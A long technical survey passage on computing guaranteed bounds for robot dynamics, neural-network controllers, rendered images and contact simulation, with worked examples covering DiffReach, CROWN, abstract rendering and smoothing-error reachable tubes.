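The six is a binomial coefficient. Differentiating xⁿ k times and dividing by k! gives xⁿ⁻ᵏ multiplied by n!/(k!(n − k)!), which is 6 when n = 4 and k = 2. AutoBound uses xⁿ⁻ᵏ without the multiplier. Streeter and Dillon prove that the same formula gives the ratio for any polynomial as the range shrinks around zero, where n is the lowest power above k in the polynomial.

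For a longer program, AutoBound goes through the operations in order, as forward mode does, but carries a polynomial of degree k whose last coefficient is an interval. When a multiplication produces terms of degree above k, AutoBound absorbs them into that interval. For functions such as the exponential, it uses the tightest possible remainder ranges. On eˣ/(2 + x) with x in [−1, 1], AutoBound's second-order remainder range is [−0.14, 0.70], compared with [−2.64, 4.04] for the classical method.

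The same rules help with Drake's system −x + x³. For x in [0.45, 0.55] and d = x − 0.5, they give

−0.375 − 0.25d + [1.45, 1.55]·d²

which lies in [−0.3875, −0.3586]. The width is 0.029, compared with about 0.04 for immrax's Jacobian-based bound and 0.025 for the true range.

Since I·(x − x₀)ᵏ is zero at x₀, AutoBound's upper bound equals the function there. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (Streeter, 2023) uses this to choose step sizes for an optimizer. An ordinary gradient step can overshoot and increase the loss. Moving to the lowest point of the upper bound avoids this, because the bound there is no higher than the current loss.

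### Carrying the linear part through time

DiffReach, the tool that Shen and Chou compared with immrax, applies a related idea to whole trajectories. It works with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. Unlike AutoBound's remainder, this interval doesn't shrink near x₀.

The number of terms in a general polynomial grows quickly with the number of variables, and graphics processors work best on arrays whose size is fixed in advance. DiffReach therefore keeps only

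c + A·z + I

where c is a constant, A is a matrix and I is a box of remainders. The vector z contains the uncertainty in each starting variable, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the time since the start of the step. For 72 state variables, A has 5,256 entries, whereas storing every quadratic term would take almost 200,000 more. (An optional version adds only the products of time with the entries of z, which doubles the size of the linear part.)

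If the mass on a spring starts with its position and velocity both within 0.1 of zero, its position at time t is 0.1·(z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t). At any fixed time this is linear in z, so the matrix A can represent it. After one full oscillation, A is back where it started, while the plain box had grown to 535 times its original width. DiffReach's remainders are still boxes, so they can suffer from the wrapping effect. To limit this, DiffReach keeps a short record of recent remainders instead of merging them all at once.

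To move forward in time, DiffReach uses Picard iteration. Any solution of dx/dt = f(x) satisfies

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The method puts a guess for x into the right side and uses the result as the next guess. For dx/dt = −x with x(0) = 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds, the guess x = 1 gives 1 − t, which already has the highest degree the linear form allows.

To find a remainder, DiffReach then tries an interval, say [−0.01, 0.01], and repeats the iteration with 1 − t plus that interval. The result is 1 − t + t²/2 plus an error of at most 0.01·0.1 = 0.001. Since t²/2 is at most 0.005, the new remainder is [−0.001, 0.006]. It fits inside the proposed interval, which proves that the true solution stays within the proposed bounds for the whole step. Another repetition tightens the remainder to [−0.0006, 0.0051], and the true error at the end of the step is 0.0048. If DiffReach had proposed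 [0, 0.004], the new remainder would have been [−0.0004, 0.005], which doesn't fit inside the proposal, and DiffReach would have tried a larger interval.

This check covers the error from dividing time into steps, which the immrax experiments left out. The resulting bound applies to the exact solution of the differential equation at every moment, including between steps.

### Lines above and below a neural network

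Many robots use a neural network as their controller, and some simulators use one to model the dynamics. DiffReach bounds these networks with CROWN, a method from neural network verification that finds two linear functions of the input, one always below the network's output and one always above it.

A typical network alternates between linear operations and a simple nonlinear function such as relu(x), which is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Consider the tiny network

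y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

for x in [−1, 1]. The first term is just x + 1, because x + 1 is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the first term and [0, 1] for the second, so it puts y in [−1, 2].

CROWN bounds relu with lines instead. For x in [−1, 1], relu(x) is never below x and never above (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 and at most (x + 1) − x = 1. Over the whole range, this gives [0, 1], which is the exact range of y. In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output, so it can choose the lower or upper line for each relu according to whether that relu raises or lowers the output.

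CROWN's two lines can have different slopes, but DiffReach's c + A·z + I has only one slope for each variable, so Shen and Chou require the lines to be parallel. In the example, relu(x) lies in x/2 + [0, 0.5], so y lies in x/2 + [0.5, 1]. This widens the range of y to [0, 1.5], but the bounds still reflect that y tends to rise with x.

That information matters when the network controls a robot. DiffReach bounds the controller's output at each control update, holds it constant until the next update, and uses Picard iteration to bound the motion in between. Some earlier tools also combined Taylor models with CROWN, but they reduced the state to plain intervals before bounding the network. The resulting bounds lose the connection between a disturbance and the controller output that cancels it, as in the wind example.

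### Using gradients to shrink the reachable set

JAX can differentiate DiffReach's bounds, as it can immrax's, because they come from arithmetic on fixed-size arrays. Reverse mode gives the derivative of the reachable set's width with respect to every network weight or planned action. The gradient only guides changes to the weights or actions, and DiffReach recomputes the bounds afterwards, so a poor gradient can waste time but can't make a bound wrong.

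For training, Shen and Chou minimize

prediction or tracking error + λ·log(1 + total width)

where the total width adds up the widths of all state variables at all time steps. Early in training, the sets can grow so large that their gradients are useless. The procedure therefore starts with predictions one step ahead and gradually lengthens them, while reducing the starting uncertainty to its target value.

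Narrower sets are clearly good when the network is a controller, because they mean the controlled robot responds less to disturbances. Their benefit is less clear when the network is a model of the robot, because the penalty rewards a model in which disturbances die out, whether or not they do in reality, and only the prediction error counteracts this. Shen and Chou followed 64 sampled starting states from each box through the true dynamics, and the results are fairly reassuring. The sets from models trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the sampled spread than those from ordinarily trained models, and prediction and tracking got only slightly worse.

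To plan, the robot samples many action sequences and scores each by its task cost, plus a penalty if the reachable set is unsafe or too large. It can then refine the best sequence by gradient descent. The robot carries out the first few actions and plans again. Because safety is a penalty, the planner can still choose a sequence whose reachable set touches an obstacle if it finds nothing that scores better. The engineer can see this from the set.

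### Pushing a block and flying a drone

The main experiments had two tasks. In one, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal while keeping it out of a forbidden area. In the other, a quadrotor flies to a goal past a spherical obstacle. Most of the models in these tasks were learned:

| | Pushing | Quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model for planning | learned from the physics simulator Pymunk | learned from simulated flights |
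| Model of motion between control updates | learned from Pymunk | written equations, 12 state variables |
| Controller | learned | learned |

A bound on a learned model covers only that model. The bounds for the quadrotor's low-level flight cover the standard rigid-body equations, while those for pushing cover a small network's predictions about the block, so the real block can leave the computed set wherever the network is wrong. Shen and Chou acknowledge this and suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error, but they did not include one in these experiments.

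They compared their planner with two baselines that don't use reachable sets, one with the networks trained for narrow sets and the other with ordinary networks. With small disturbances or none, all three had similar success rates. With large disturbances, their planner succeeded most often, and the baseline with ordinary networks did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one pushing failure, that baseline moved the pusher too close to the block, bumped it by accident and never recovered.

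A Kuka robot arm also carried out the pushing task, replanning about ten times a second, or five times with gradient refinement. This shows that the computation is fast enough for a real robot. Shen and Chou describe the hardware test as qualitative, so it gives no evidence about how often the method succeeds or the real block stays inside the computed bounds.

Speed was the clearest result. On a randomly initialized network over ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. It also handled larger systems faster than simulating 100,000 sampled starting states:

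| System | State variables | DiffReach | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quadrotor | 12 | 0.14 s | 0.26 s |
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 0.20 s | 2.25 s |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 0.05 s | 1.09 s |

For the six quadrotors, which a spring-like force pulled towards the centre of the group, the position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled spread after 100 steps. Sampling misses extreme cases, so the true excess is smaller. The bounds were looser for the arm. Its hand position had a bound of 0.84 by 1.23, compared with a sampled spread of 0.48 by 0.63. Splitting the starting box into 512 pieces reduced the bound to 0.74 by 0.90 and took 0.39 seconds.

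The bounds are still loose on long flights. When Shen and Chou made the quadrotor runs five times longer, the typical set for the learned controller had 18.6 times the sampled volume. That figure leaves out the 42% of runs whose bounds grew to infinity. Splitting the ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24%.

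### Every image a camera could capture

A robot that steers by camera also needs bounds on its images, because uncertainty about the robot's position makes the image that its network receives uncertain too. RADIUM differentiates a renderer to find images that cause failures, but its gradients don't capture the jump in colour at the edge of an object. If that edge could cross a pixel, a guaranteed range for the pixel has to include the colours on both sides.

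*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such ranges for Gaussian splat scenes with up to hundreds of thousands of partly transparent blobs. Given a range of camera poses, the program returns a lower and an upper image that bound, pixel by pixel, every image the renderer could produce from those poses. A later paper, also called *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network gives the colour and opacity at each point in space, and passes the resulting images on to vision networks.

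To colour a pixel, a splat renderer converts each blob to the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates how opaque it is at that pixel, and blends the blobs from front to back. CROWN can put linear bounds on most of these operations, but two needed new methods.

The opacity step inverts a small matrix that describes the blob's shape. The usual formula divides by the determinant, so the result becomes very large if the determinant's range comes close to zero. The new method uses a Taylor series around a fixed matrix, as in 1/(1 − d) = 1 + d + d² + …, and adds a bound on the remaining terms. If the relative deviation from the fixed matrix is 0.3, the remainder after the eighth power is about 0.3⁹/0.7, or 0.00003, times the size of the fixed inverse. In one example, the width of the bound fell from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

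Blending requires sorting the blobs by depth, which works badly with intervals. Ji and colleagues give an example with two white blobs, one with opacity 0.8 at depth x and the other with opacity 0.5 at depth x + 1. The second is always behind the first, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.9. But if x lies in [−1, 1], the depth ranges are [−1, 1] and [0, 2], which overlap. Interval analysis then allows either blob to be in front, and even allows the same blob to occupy both positions. It returns a brightness range of [0.6, 1.2], which includes values brighter than white.

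The new method compares depths in pairs instead of sorting them. For each pair, it checks whether (x + 1) − x is positive. The linear parts cancel and leave 1, which is always positive, so the brightness is exactly 0.9.

For NeRFs, where the order of points along a ray is fixed, the method blends from back to front so that each opacity appears only once in the calculation. In an example with five points, this gives bounds of [0.826, 0.926], while the usual formula gives [0.780, 1.029] and sampling gives a range of [0.831, 0.922].

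### How tight the image bounds are

Ji and colleagues measured the average distance between the lower and upper colours of a pixel. On this scale, 0 means that the colour is certain, and 1.73 means that it could be anything from black to white. The sampled column gives the spread among rendered images:

| Scene and camera range | Splats | NeRF | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lego bulldozer, turn of 0.1 radians | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
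| Street with trees, shift of 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Airport, roll of 0.03 radians | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden, shift of 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

These bounds took 4 to 43 minutes each to compute, for images of at most 160 by 160 pixels. The paper's abstract gives an over-approximation error of up to 3%, but in this table the computed gap is between 1.1 and 4.5 times the sampled gap. Sampling underestimates the true spread, which explains part of the difference.

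The only earlier method of this kind works on scenes made of triangles and handles camera shifts but not rotations. Li and colleagues' method was up to 14 times faster in their comparison. Its average gaps were similar for the smallest shifts, but its gaps were up to about five times wider for larger ones.

The scene also affects how tight the bounds are. Long, thin blobs have nearly singular matrices, so tiny changes in a matrix can cause large changes in its inverse. In one case, an entry of the matrix varied by about 1%, while the matching entry of the inverse ranged from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin blobs, which made the bounds much tighter. Building the model with verification in mind helps here, as it does with DiffReach's networks.

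### Certifying what a network sees

Ji and colleagues then used CROWN to pass the image bounds through networks that classify objects, estimate their position or detect them. They divided each camera path into short intervals and counted those on which the network was certain to be correct:

| Task | Scene | Correct in all samples | Certified | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify an airplane | splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
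| Classify a truck | splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Estimate an airplane's position | splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 hours |
| Estimate a truck's position | NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 53 minutes |
| Detect an airplane | NeRF | 92.2% | 80.4% | 2 hours |

A position estimate counts as correct if it is within 20% of the true value. The true share lies between the two percentages, because sampling can miss an error and the proof can fail on a safe interval. Proofs fail partly because the method bounds each pixel separately, so the network has to give the right answer even for combinations of pixel values that no camera could capture.

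For the airplane, a full circle at a distance of 40 m was divided into 62,832 intervals, each covering about 4 mm of camera travel and taking about a second to process. A robot whose position is uncertain by 10 cm in each of three directions would need about 15,600 pieces measuring 4 mm on each side. At about a second each, these would take more than four hours for a single moment of a rollout, before allowing for any uncertainty in the camera's direction.

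The certificates also cover only the reconstructed scene, and some reconstructions were poor. For the garden scene, the splat images differed from the real photographs by about 12% of full brightness (the root-mean-square error implied by the reported signal-to-noise ratio). A real image can therefore easily fall outside the computed bounds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls it an open question whether NeRFs and Gaussian splats are sound substitutes for reality.

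Ji and colleagues leave the control of a moving robot to future work. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) already covers the full loop of camera, controller and motion, with the camera replaced by a network trained to produce an image from the robot's state. This makes the loop easier to analyse, but the result then depends on the accuracy of both that network and the model of the motion. The method was tested on a braking car in CARLA and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

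Two other approaches assume that the robot is looking at an object of known shape, such as a landing marker, so they don't need to reconstruct a whole scene. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) encloses all the images that a set of candidate poses could produce, then uses the actual camera image to rule out candidates. The remaining poses are certain to include the true one if the models of the camera and the object are right. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds a network that estimates the pose with a certified limit on its error, provided that the object is fully visible against an uncluttered background.

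## Contact: when derivatives mislead, and how to bound the error

Most guaranteed bounds so far avoid the equations of contact. DiffReach used a trained network to predict how a pushed block moves, and the immrax analysis of a walker treated each footfall separately. But most useful robots touch things, and a simulator's derivatives are least reliable during contact.

Suppose a finger is 2 cm from a block and moves forward by u cm. The block moves by u − 2 cm if u is greater than 2, and otherwise stays where it is. The derivative of the block's position with respect to u is therefore 0 before contact and 1 afterwards. Both values are correct, but an optimizer that starts at u = 1 has no gradient to follow toward the longer push that would move the block. A search for failures can stall in the same way. If J measures only collision force, its derivative is zero for a gust that leaves a drone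 1 cm short of a wall, just as it is in calm air. According to Newbury and colleagues, some simulators add a small artificial slope before contact to avoid this problem.

### Averages that miss the jump

Many training methods minimize the average of J over random noise, which turns a jump into a slope. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared two ways to estimate the derivative of that average. The first differentiates each run and averages the results. The second uses only the costs. If w is Gaussian noise added to θ, with standard deviation σ, it averages

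(J(θ + w) − J(θ)) · w/σ²

which is positive if runs with positive noise tend to cost more. When J is continuous and its slope is limited, both methods are right on average. When J jumps, only the second is.

In the fading-brakes example, suppose the car's speed follows a normal distribution with mean 10.5 m/s and standard deviation 0.5 m/s, and b = 5. Raising the mean speed lengthens the average stopping distance at a rate of 4.57 m per m/s. About 2.37 of this comes from the slopes on either side of the jump, and 2.20 comes from more runs in which the car is going fast enough for its brakes to fade. Automatic differentiation misses the second part, so the average of the derivatives settles at 2.37 however many runs the engineer adds.

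Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the error in theory but not in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 m/s wide, the derivative on it is about 2,800. With 100 runs, there is a 92% chance that none lands on the ramp, in which case the estimate is again about 2.4. If one does, the estimate is about 30. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It is dangerous because the 100 derivatives usually agree closely, so the estimate looks precise. Simulators often use such a ramp for friction, which in reality reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding does, so a narrower ramp is more realistic but makes the derivatives worse.

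Stiff contact can make derivatives less useful even without empirical bias. In one test, Suh and colleagues modelled contact as a spring and optimized the forces on a block that pushes another block to a goal over 200 time steps. The derivatives worked better than the cost-only method at a spring stiffness of 10, but worse at 1,000 because they varied so much between runs. Chaotic motion has a similar effect, since small sensitivities multiply over a long rollout.

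In a tennis task, a controller with 21 parameters had to bounce balls to a target, and each ball could either hit the paddle or just miss it. The derivative-based method ended with a policy that still missed many balls, while the method that used only cost values found a good one. Bad derivatives can therefore change the final design as well as slow the search.

Suh and colleagues proposed a weighted mix of the two estimates, which relies less on the derivatives when the two differ by more than a chosen threshold. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and found that useful thresholds ranged from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. It proposed a different test, which detects misleading derivatives by checking whether the costs vary a lot between nearby settings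 while the derivatives barely vary and are small on average. Such derivatives can't account for the variation in cost. The test worked on all the tasks without being retuned for each one, even with few samples.

Onoda and colleagues also asked whether missed jumps are the main problem in practice. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper and a four-legged robot, with contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer than in an earlier study. The best method weighted the two estimates by their measured variance, separately at each time step, and did not look for jumps. They conclude that variance was the main obstacle on these benchmarks. This is good news for training, but it may carry over less well to safety testing, because the benchmarks measure average reward and a tester may be looking for a rare event that doesn't show up in an average.

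The choice of contact model also matters. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, 2022) compared the gradients from four kinds of model and found that they are not always correct.

### A bounce between two time steps

Time steps cause a different error, which explains why the derivative has the wrong sign in Hu and colleagues' bouncing ball example. Suppose a ball starts at height q, moves down at 1 m/s without gravity, and bounces off the floor without losing speed. After T seconds its height is T − q, so the derivative with respect to q is −1.

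A simple simulator reverses the ball's velocity at the first time step after it passes through the floor. Raising the starting height q very slightly usually doesn't change which step that is, so the whole simulated path moves up by the same amount and the derivative of the final height is +1. Each time q rises by one step's worth of travel, h, the bounce comes one step later and the final height drops by 2h. The final height is a sawtooth in q, falling on average but rising between the drops. Shorter time steps make the teeth smaller without changing their slope, so the simulated height converges to the right value while its derivative stays wrong. Hu and colleagues corrected this by calculating the exact moment of impact within the step.

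In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) studied MuJoCo XLA, the JAX version of MuJoCo. Its contacts behave roughly like stiff springs, so a bounce takes several time steps and shorter steps correct the derivative. But with stiff contacts and the default step of 0.002 seconds, the distance a tossed object travelled oscillated rapidly as they varied its starting speed. The automatic derivatives fluctuated with it and disagreed with finite differences. The error grows with the stiffness of the contact, the speed of the impact and the length of the time step.

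Using tiny steps throughout would be too slow, so Paulus and colleagues made the step length adaptive. The program calculates each step with two methods of different accuracy and shortens the step if their results differ too much. On a bouncing cube, this reduced the errors in the result and its gradient by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. They also smoothed the collision detection code, which had branched on conditions such as whether a cylinder lies parallel to the floor. After both changes, the automatic derivatives nearly matched finite differences.

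Neither change helps before contact, when the correct derivative is zero. To get a nonzero derivative there, Paulus and colleagues run the simulation with the ordinary forces but differentiate a version in which nearby objects also repel each other at a distance. In the finger example, the block stays still at u = 1 but its reported derivative is positive, which leads an optimizer to push further. Because this is deliberately not the derivative of the simulation that ran, a Jacobian-based bound that used it could be wrong, though RADIUM's accept-or-reject step could still work with it.

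Paulus and colleagues tested the method on 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube. With smoothed collision detection, gradient descent estimated the side length to within about 5%, and adaptive steps improved the estimate further. When the first guess was 6 or 14 cm, the search stalled or barely improved without the artificial forces. With adaptive steps and the 14 cm guess, the simulated cube started so deep in the table that the steps became tiny, and the researchers had to stop those runs until they loosened the error tolerance.

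The gradient-based planner also planned movements for a simulated hand with 39 muscle-tendon units. It could reliably swap two balls in the palm, while a planner that tried up to 1,024 random plans at a time struggled. The gradient-based planner didn't need the artificial forces for this task because gravity already kept the balls against the hand. It did need them in a second task, where a racket had to deflect a ball that would otherwise miss both hands.

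With gradients, though, the ball swap took 2.9 hours plus 2.2 hours of compilation, compared with 35 minutes for the sampling planner. Artificial forces also work poorly for grasping, because together they push the object away from the approaching hand.

### Differentiating through a contact solver

Paulus and colleagues blame the long run times mainly on inefficient automatic differentiation of the simulator. MuJoCo finds contact forces by solving an optimization problem at each time step, and the tool has to go back through the solver's iterations. As a remedy, they suggest implicit differentiation, which uses only the conditions the solution satisfies.

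The smallest example has one object and one wall. The object would move to position q if nothing were in the way, but the wall keeps its position x at 0 or above. The solver minimizes

(x − q)²/2, subject to x ≥ 0

and the solution is max(q, 0). If λ is the force from the wall, the solution satisfies

x − q − λ = 0, x ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, x·λ = 0

The last condition means that the wall pushes only when the object touches it. Differentiating the two equations with respect to q gives

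dx/dq − dλ/dq = 1 and λ·dx/dq + x·dλ/dq = 0

so dx/dq = x/(x + λ). This is 1 when the object is away from the wall and 0 when it presses against it. If it touches the wall without pressing, the formula gives 0/0, because the true solution has a kink there.

A robot with many contacts has a large system of such equations, but they are linear in the unknown derivatives and share the same matrix for every parameter. An engineer who wants only the gradient of a single objective function can compute it with the adjoint method, which solves one linear system regardless of the number of parameters.

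The formula assumes the solver has finished. Suppose q = 0.01 and the solver stops early at x = 0.012 and λ = 0.002. The position is off by only 0.002, but the formula gives a derivative of 0.86 instead of 1. Newbury and colleagues describe this problem for a common iterative solver, which doesn't guarantee that the contact conditions hold when it stops.

Smoothing removes the kink by replacing x·λ = 0 with x·λ = k, for a small positive k. This is the same as dropping the constraint and adding −k·ln(x) to the function being minimized, which rises steeply near the wall. The solution becomes

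x = (q + √(q² + 4k))/2

and the formula for dx/dq still applies. With k = 0.01, an object pressed against the wall with q = −0.3 now has a derivative of 0.08 instead of 0. At q = 0 the derivative is 0.5. But the wall now pushes from a distance, so for q = 0 the object stops 0.1 away from it. A plan that relies on such forces can fail on the real robot.

### A bound on the smoothing error

Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, plan with the smoothed model and bound its error. In their simulator, the state x contains the positions of the robot's joints and of the object, and the input u is the position that the robot's controller aims for. Let f₀ be the step function of the original model and f_k that of the smoothed one. Their theorem states that

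f₀(x, u) = f_k(x, u) − P⁻¹ · Σᵢ Gᵢᵀ · (∂λᵢ/∂k) · k · wᵢ

where every wᵢ lies between 1 and 2. Here λᵢ is the smoothed force at contact i. The contact Jacobian Gᵢ converts movements of the joints and the object into movement at that contact, and its transpose converts contact forces back. P contains the stiffness of the robot's controller and the mass of the object divided by the square of the time step.

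For each contact, an engineer multiplies k by the rate at which the contact force changes with k, then converts the result into a movement. The true next state differs from the smoothed one by between one and two of these movements per contact. The rates come from the same linear system that supplies the other derivatives, so the bound takes little extra computation.

For the object and the wall, P and G are both 1, and the unit is k/√(q² + 4k). With k = 0.01:

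| q | True position | Smoothed position | Error | Unit | Error ÷ unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.062 | 0.045 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.330 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 1.09 |

The ratio stays in this range because it equals 2r/(r + |q|), where r = √(q² + 4k). Since r is always larger than |q|, the ratio is more than 1, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when q = 0. Li and Chou's general proof adds up the change in force as k grows from 0. This change is proportional to k far from the kink, where the ratio is close to 1, and to the square root of k at the kink, where the ratio is 2.

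Subtracting 1.5 units from the smoothed position would centre the remaining error on zero, but it can destroy the useful gradient. At q = −0.3, the derivative of the corrected position is about −0.01 instead of 0.08, so an optimizer would move the wrong way. Li and Chou therefore keep the smoothed model for gradients and treat the error as a disturbance that always has the same sign.

### From the error range to a feedback policy

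The error repeats at every time step, so a plan needs feedback as well as a bound. Suppose an object falls short of the smoothed prediction by 0.05 to 0.1 at each step. After ten steps without feedback, it is between 0.5 and 1 behind. If the robot halves the shortfall before each new error is added, the shortfall never exceeds 0.2. To be sure the object reaches position 1, the planner can aim for 1.2.

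Li and Chou's method does this for all the contacts at once. It plans a trajectory with the smoothed model and linearizes the model around that trajectory. A feedback controller then adds a linear function of the deviations so far to each planned input. Under the linear model, every later deviation is a weighted sum of the w's, with weights that depend on the feedback. The possible deviations form a tube around the planned trajectory, and the method uses this tube as the robot's reachable set.

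A safety limit, such as keeping the object on the table, must hold for the whole tube. The largest value of a·w, for w between 1 and 2, is 1.5a + 0.5|a|, so adding up these terms turns each limit into an ordinary inequality that is easy to check. The optimizer then adjusts the plan and the feedback together, with a penalty on the size of the tube, and repeats the linearization after every adjustment.

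Choosing k is a compromise. In Li and Chou's tests, too little smoothing led the optimizer to a poor sequence of contacts and a large error at the goal, while more smoothing widened the tube.

### Pushing, lifting and turning

Li and Chou's main baseline also plans with smoothed contact. It limits each adjustment so that the predicted contact forces stay physically possible, but it doesn't bound the smoothing error. Their example is a system with two degrees of freedom, in which one finger pushes one object along a line. The baseline's plan relies on the artificial force at a distance, so the real object stops short of the goal. Li and Chou's plan overshoots the goal in the smoothed model but reaches it in the original model.

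The main comparison has nine degrees of freedom. Two robot arms, each with three joints in use, move and turn a bucket in a vertical plane. Li and Chou averaged the results over 1,000 simulated experiments with different starting positions and goals, with and without replanning during the motion:

| | Baseline | Li and Chou | Baseline, replanning | Li and Chou, replanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
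| Position error at the goal | 15.2 cm | 14.5 cm | 15.6 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Angle error at the goal | 5.9° | 5.4° | 5.6° | 5.7° |
| Runs that broke a constraint | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Computing time | 88.2 s | 85.9 s | 6.4 s | 7.0 s |

The clearest benefit is in safety. In the baseline's failures, the arms collided or the bucket fell off its table, even though the smoothed plan had looked safe. The improvement in accuracy is small, and both methods still miss the goal by about 15 cm on average. As with RADIUM's random tests, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. That figure covers only tasks that both planners found feasible, because Li and Chou discarded the others.

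They also tried using the original model in the forward pass and smoothed gradients in the backward pass, the same basic idea as Paulus and colleagues' artificial forces. In the example they show, the bucket again fell off the table, so good search directions weren't enough to keep the plan within its limits.

The bucket was also the only example tested on hardware. Two Kuka arms brought a real bucket close to its goal, and the bucket stayed mostly inside the computed tube, apart from noise in the position measurements. This is encouraging, but Li and Chou give no success rate for the hardware.

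The largest task, which Li and Chou ran only in simulation, has 22 degrees of freedom. A hand with 16 joints turns a cube by 90° while keeping it in place. The cube stayed inside its tube and finished 9 mm and 2.2° from the goal. Planning one second of motion took 610 seconds. Li and Chou report no baseline for this task, so the result shows that the method can handle a system of this size but not that it outperforms other methods.

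### What the certificate assumes

The theorem requires that contacts don't influence one another, i.e. Gᵢ·P⁻¹·Gⱼᵀ = 0 for any two different contacts. Two fingers holding a cube break this condition, because pushing with one presses the cube against the other. Li and Chou checked the formula numerically on the bucket task and found that it still held if each contact's effect on itself was large enough compared with its effect on the others. Their measure of this had to exceed about 0.5 and was between 1.3 and 2.1 in their experiments. These results are reasonable evidence that the formula holds for these tasks, but they don't prove it.

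Friction exposes a more basic gap. The published proof examines the sideways force only in limiting cases, and the stated range can fail between them, even with a single contact. Let n be the gap at the contact and t the sideways movement. With a friction coefficient of 1, the contact model requires n ≥ |t|. Suppose the next state minimizes

((n − 0.05)² + (t + 0.05)²)/2

The true solution is n = 0.05 and t = −0.05. Smoothing adds −(k/2)·ln(n² − t²), and with k = 0.01 the solution moves to n ≈ 0.131 and t ≈ −0.031. The error in the gap is 1.7 units, as the theorem predicts, but the sideways error is 0.019, about 7 times its unit of 0.0026. Under the theorem, t would lie between −0.036 and −0.034, which excludes the true value. The bucket results suggest that such cases may matter little there, but a guarantee for contacts with friction would need a wider range.

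The model also assumes slow motion, in which objects have no significant velocity from one step to the next. This suits careful pushing but not throwing, catching or running. The model allows contact only between the robot and an object, which rules out using one object to move another. The bounds don't cover errors in mass, friction or shape.

Smoothing an object's shape creates another error that the tube doesn't account for. The direction of the contact force jumps at the corner of a box, so Li and Chou round the geometry in one version of a two-arm box task. Without rounding, the box stayed inside its tube but finished farther from the goal than it had started. When they rounded the geometry, the box finished 9 mm from the goal but left the tube. Li and Chou expect this error to remain a small, constant offset, but they haven't bounded it.

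Finally, the tube comes from a linear model of how deviations grow, and Li and Chou ignore that model's error in their experiments. They suggest bounding the error with interval arithmetic or statistical methods and widening the tube to match.

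## From a result about the simulator to a claim about the robot

Li and Chou's tube bounds the difference between two simulated models, the smoothed one and the original. Whether a real bucket stays on its table also depends on how far the original model is from the bucket. A safety result can concern any of four objects:

| Object | Results about it | Difference from the next row |
| --- | --- | --- |
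| Continuous equations | Drake's Lyapunov proof, DiffReach's bounds | time-step error |
| Time-stepped equations | Li and Chou's tube | rounding error |
| Code in floating-point arithmetic | black-box tests, Dawson and Fan's certificates, RADIUM's failures | reality gap |
| Physical robot | hardware trials | |

An argument doesn't have to cover every row. If an engineer compares the continuous equations directly with recordings of the robot, the simulator's time-step error doesn't matter. But the proof has to use the same model as the comparison, or the engineer has to bound the difference between the two models.

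### Time steps

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses a pendulum as its running example, with a length of 1 m and time steps of 0.05 seconds. Without friction or other disturbances, the continuous equations keep the swing the same size forever, but Euler's method makes it grow. For small swings, each step multiplies the size by √(1 + gh²/l), where g is gravity, l the length and h the time step. Here the factor is 1.012, so a swing of 0.1 radians grows to about 0.33 radians in five seconds.

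The backward Euler method, which uses the speed and angle at the end of each step, has the opposite error. It divides the swing by the same factor, shrinking it to 0.03 radians. A correct proof about this version could show that the pendulum almost comes to rest, although it never does under the continuous equations. With steps ten times shorter, both methods are still wrong by 12 or 13% after five seconds.

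By Taylor's theorem, the error in the angle after one Euler step is at most h²/2 times the largest angular acceleration during the step. The pendulum's acceleration never exceeds 9.81 rad/s², so the error per step is at most 0.0123 radians. A tool can add this error, and a similar one for the speed, as disturbances at every step, so that its bounds cover the continuous equations at the step times. DiffReach's check on Picard iteration also covers the times between steps.

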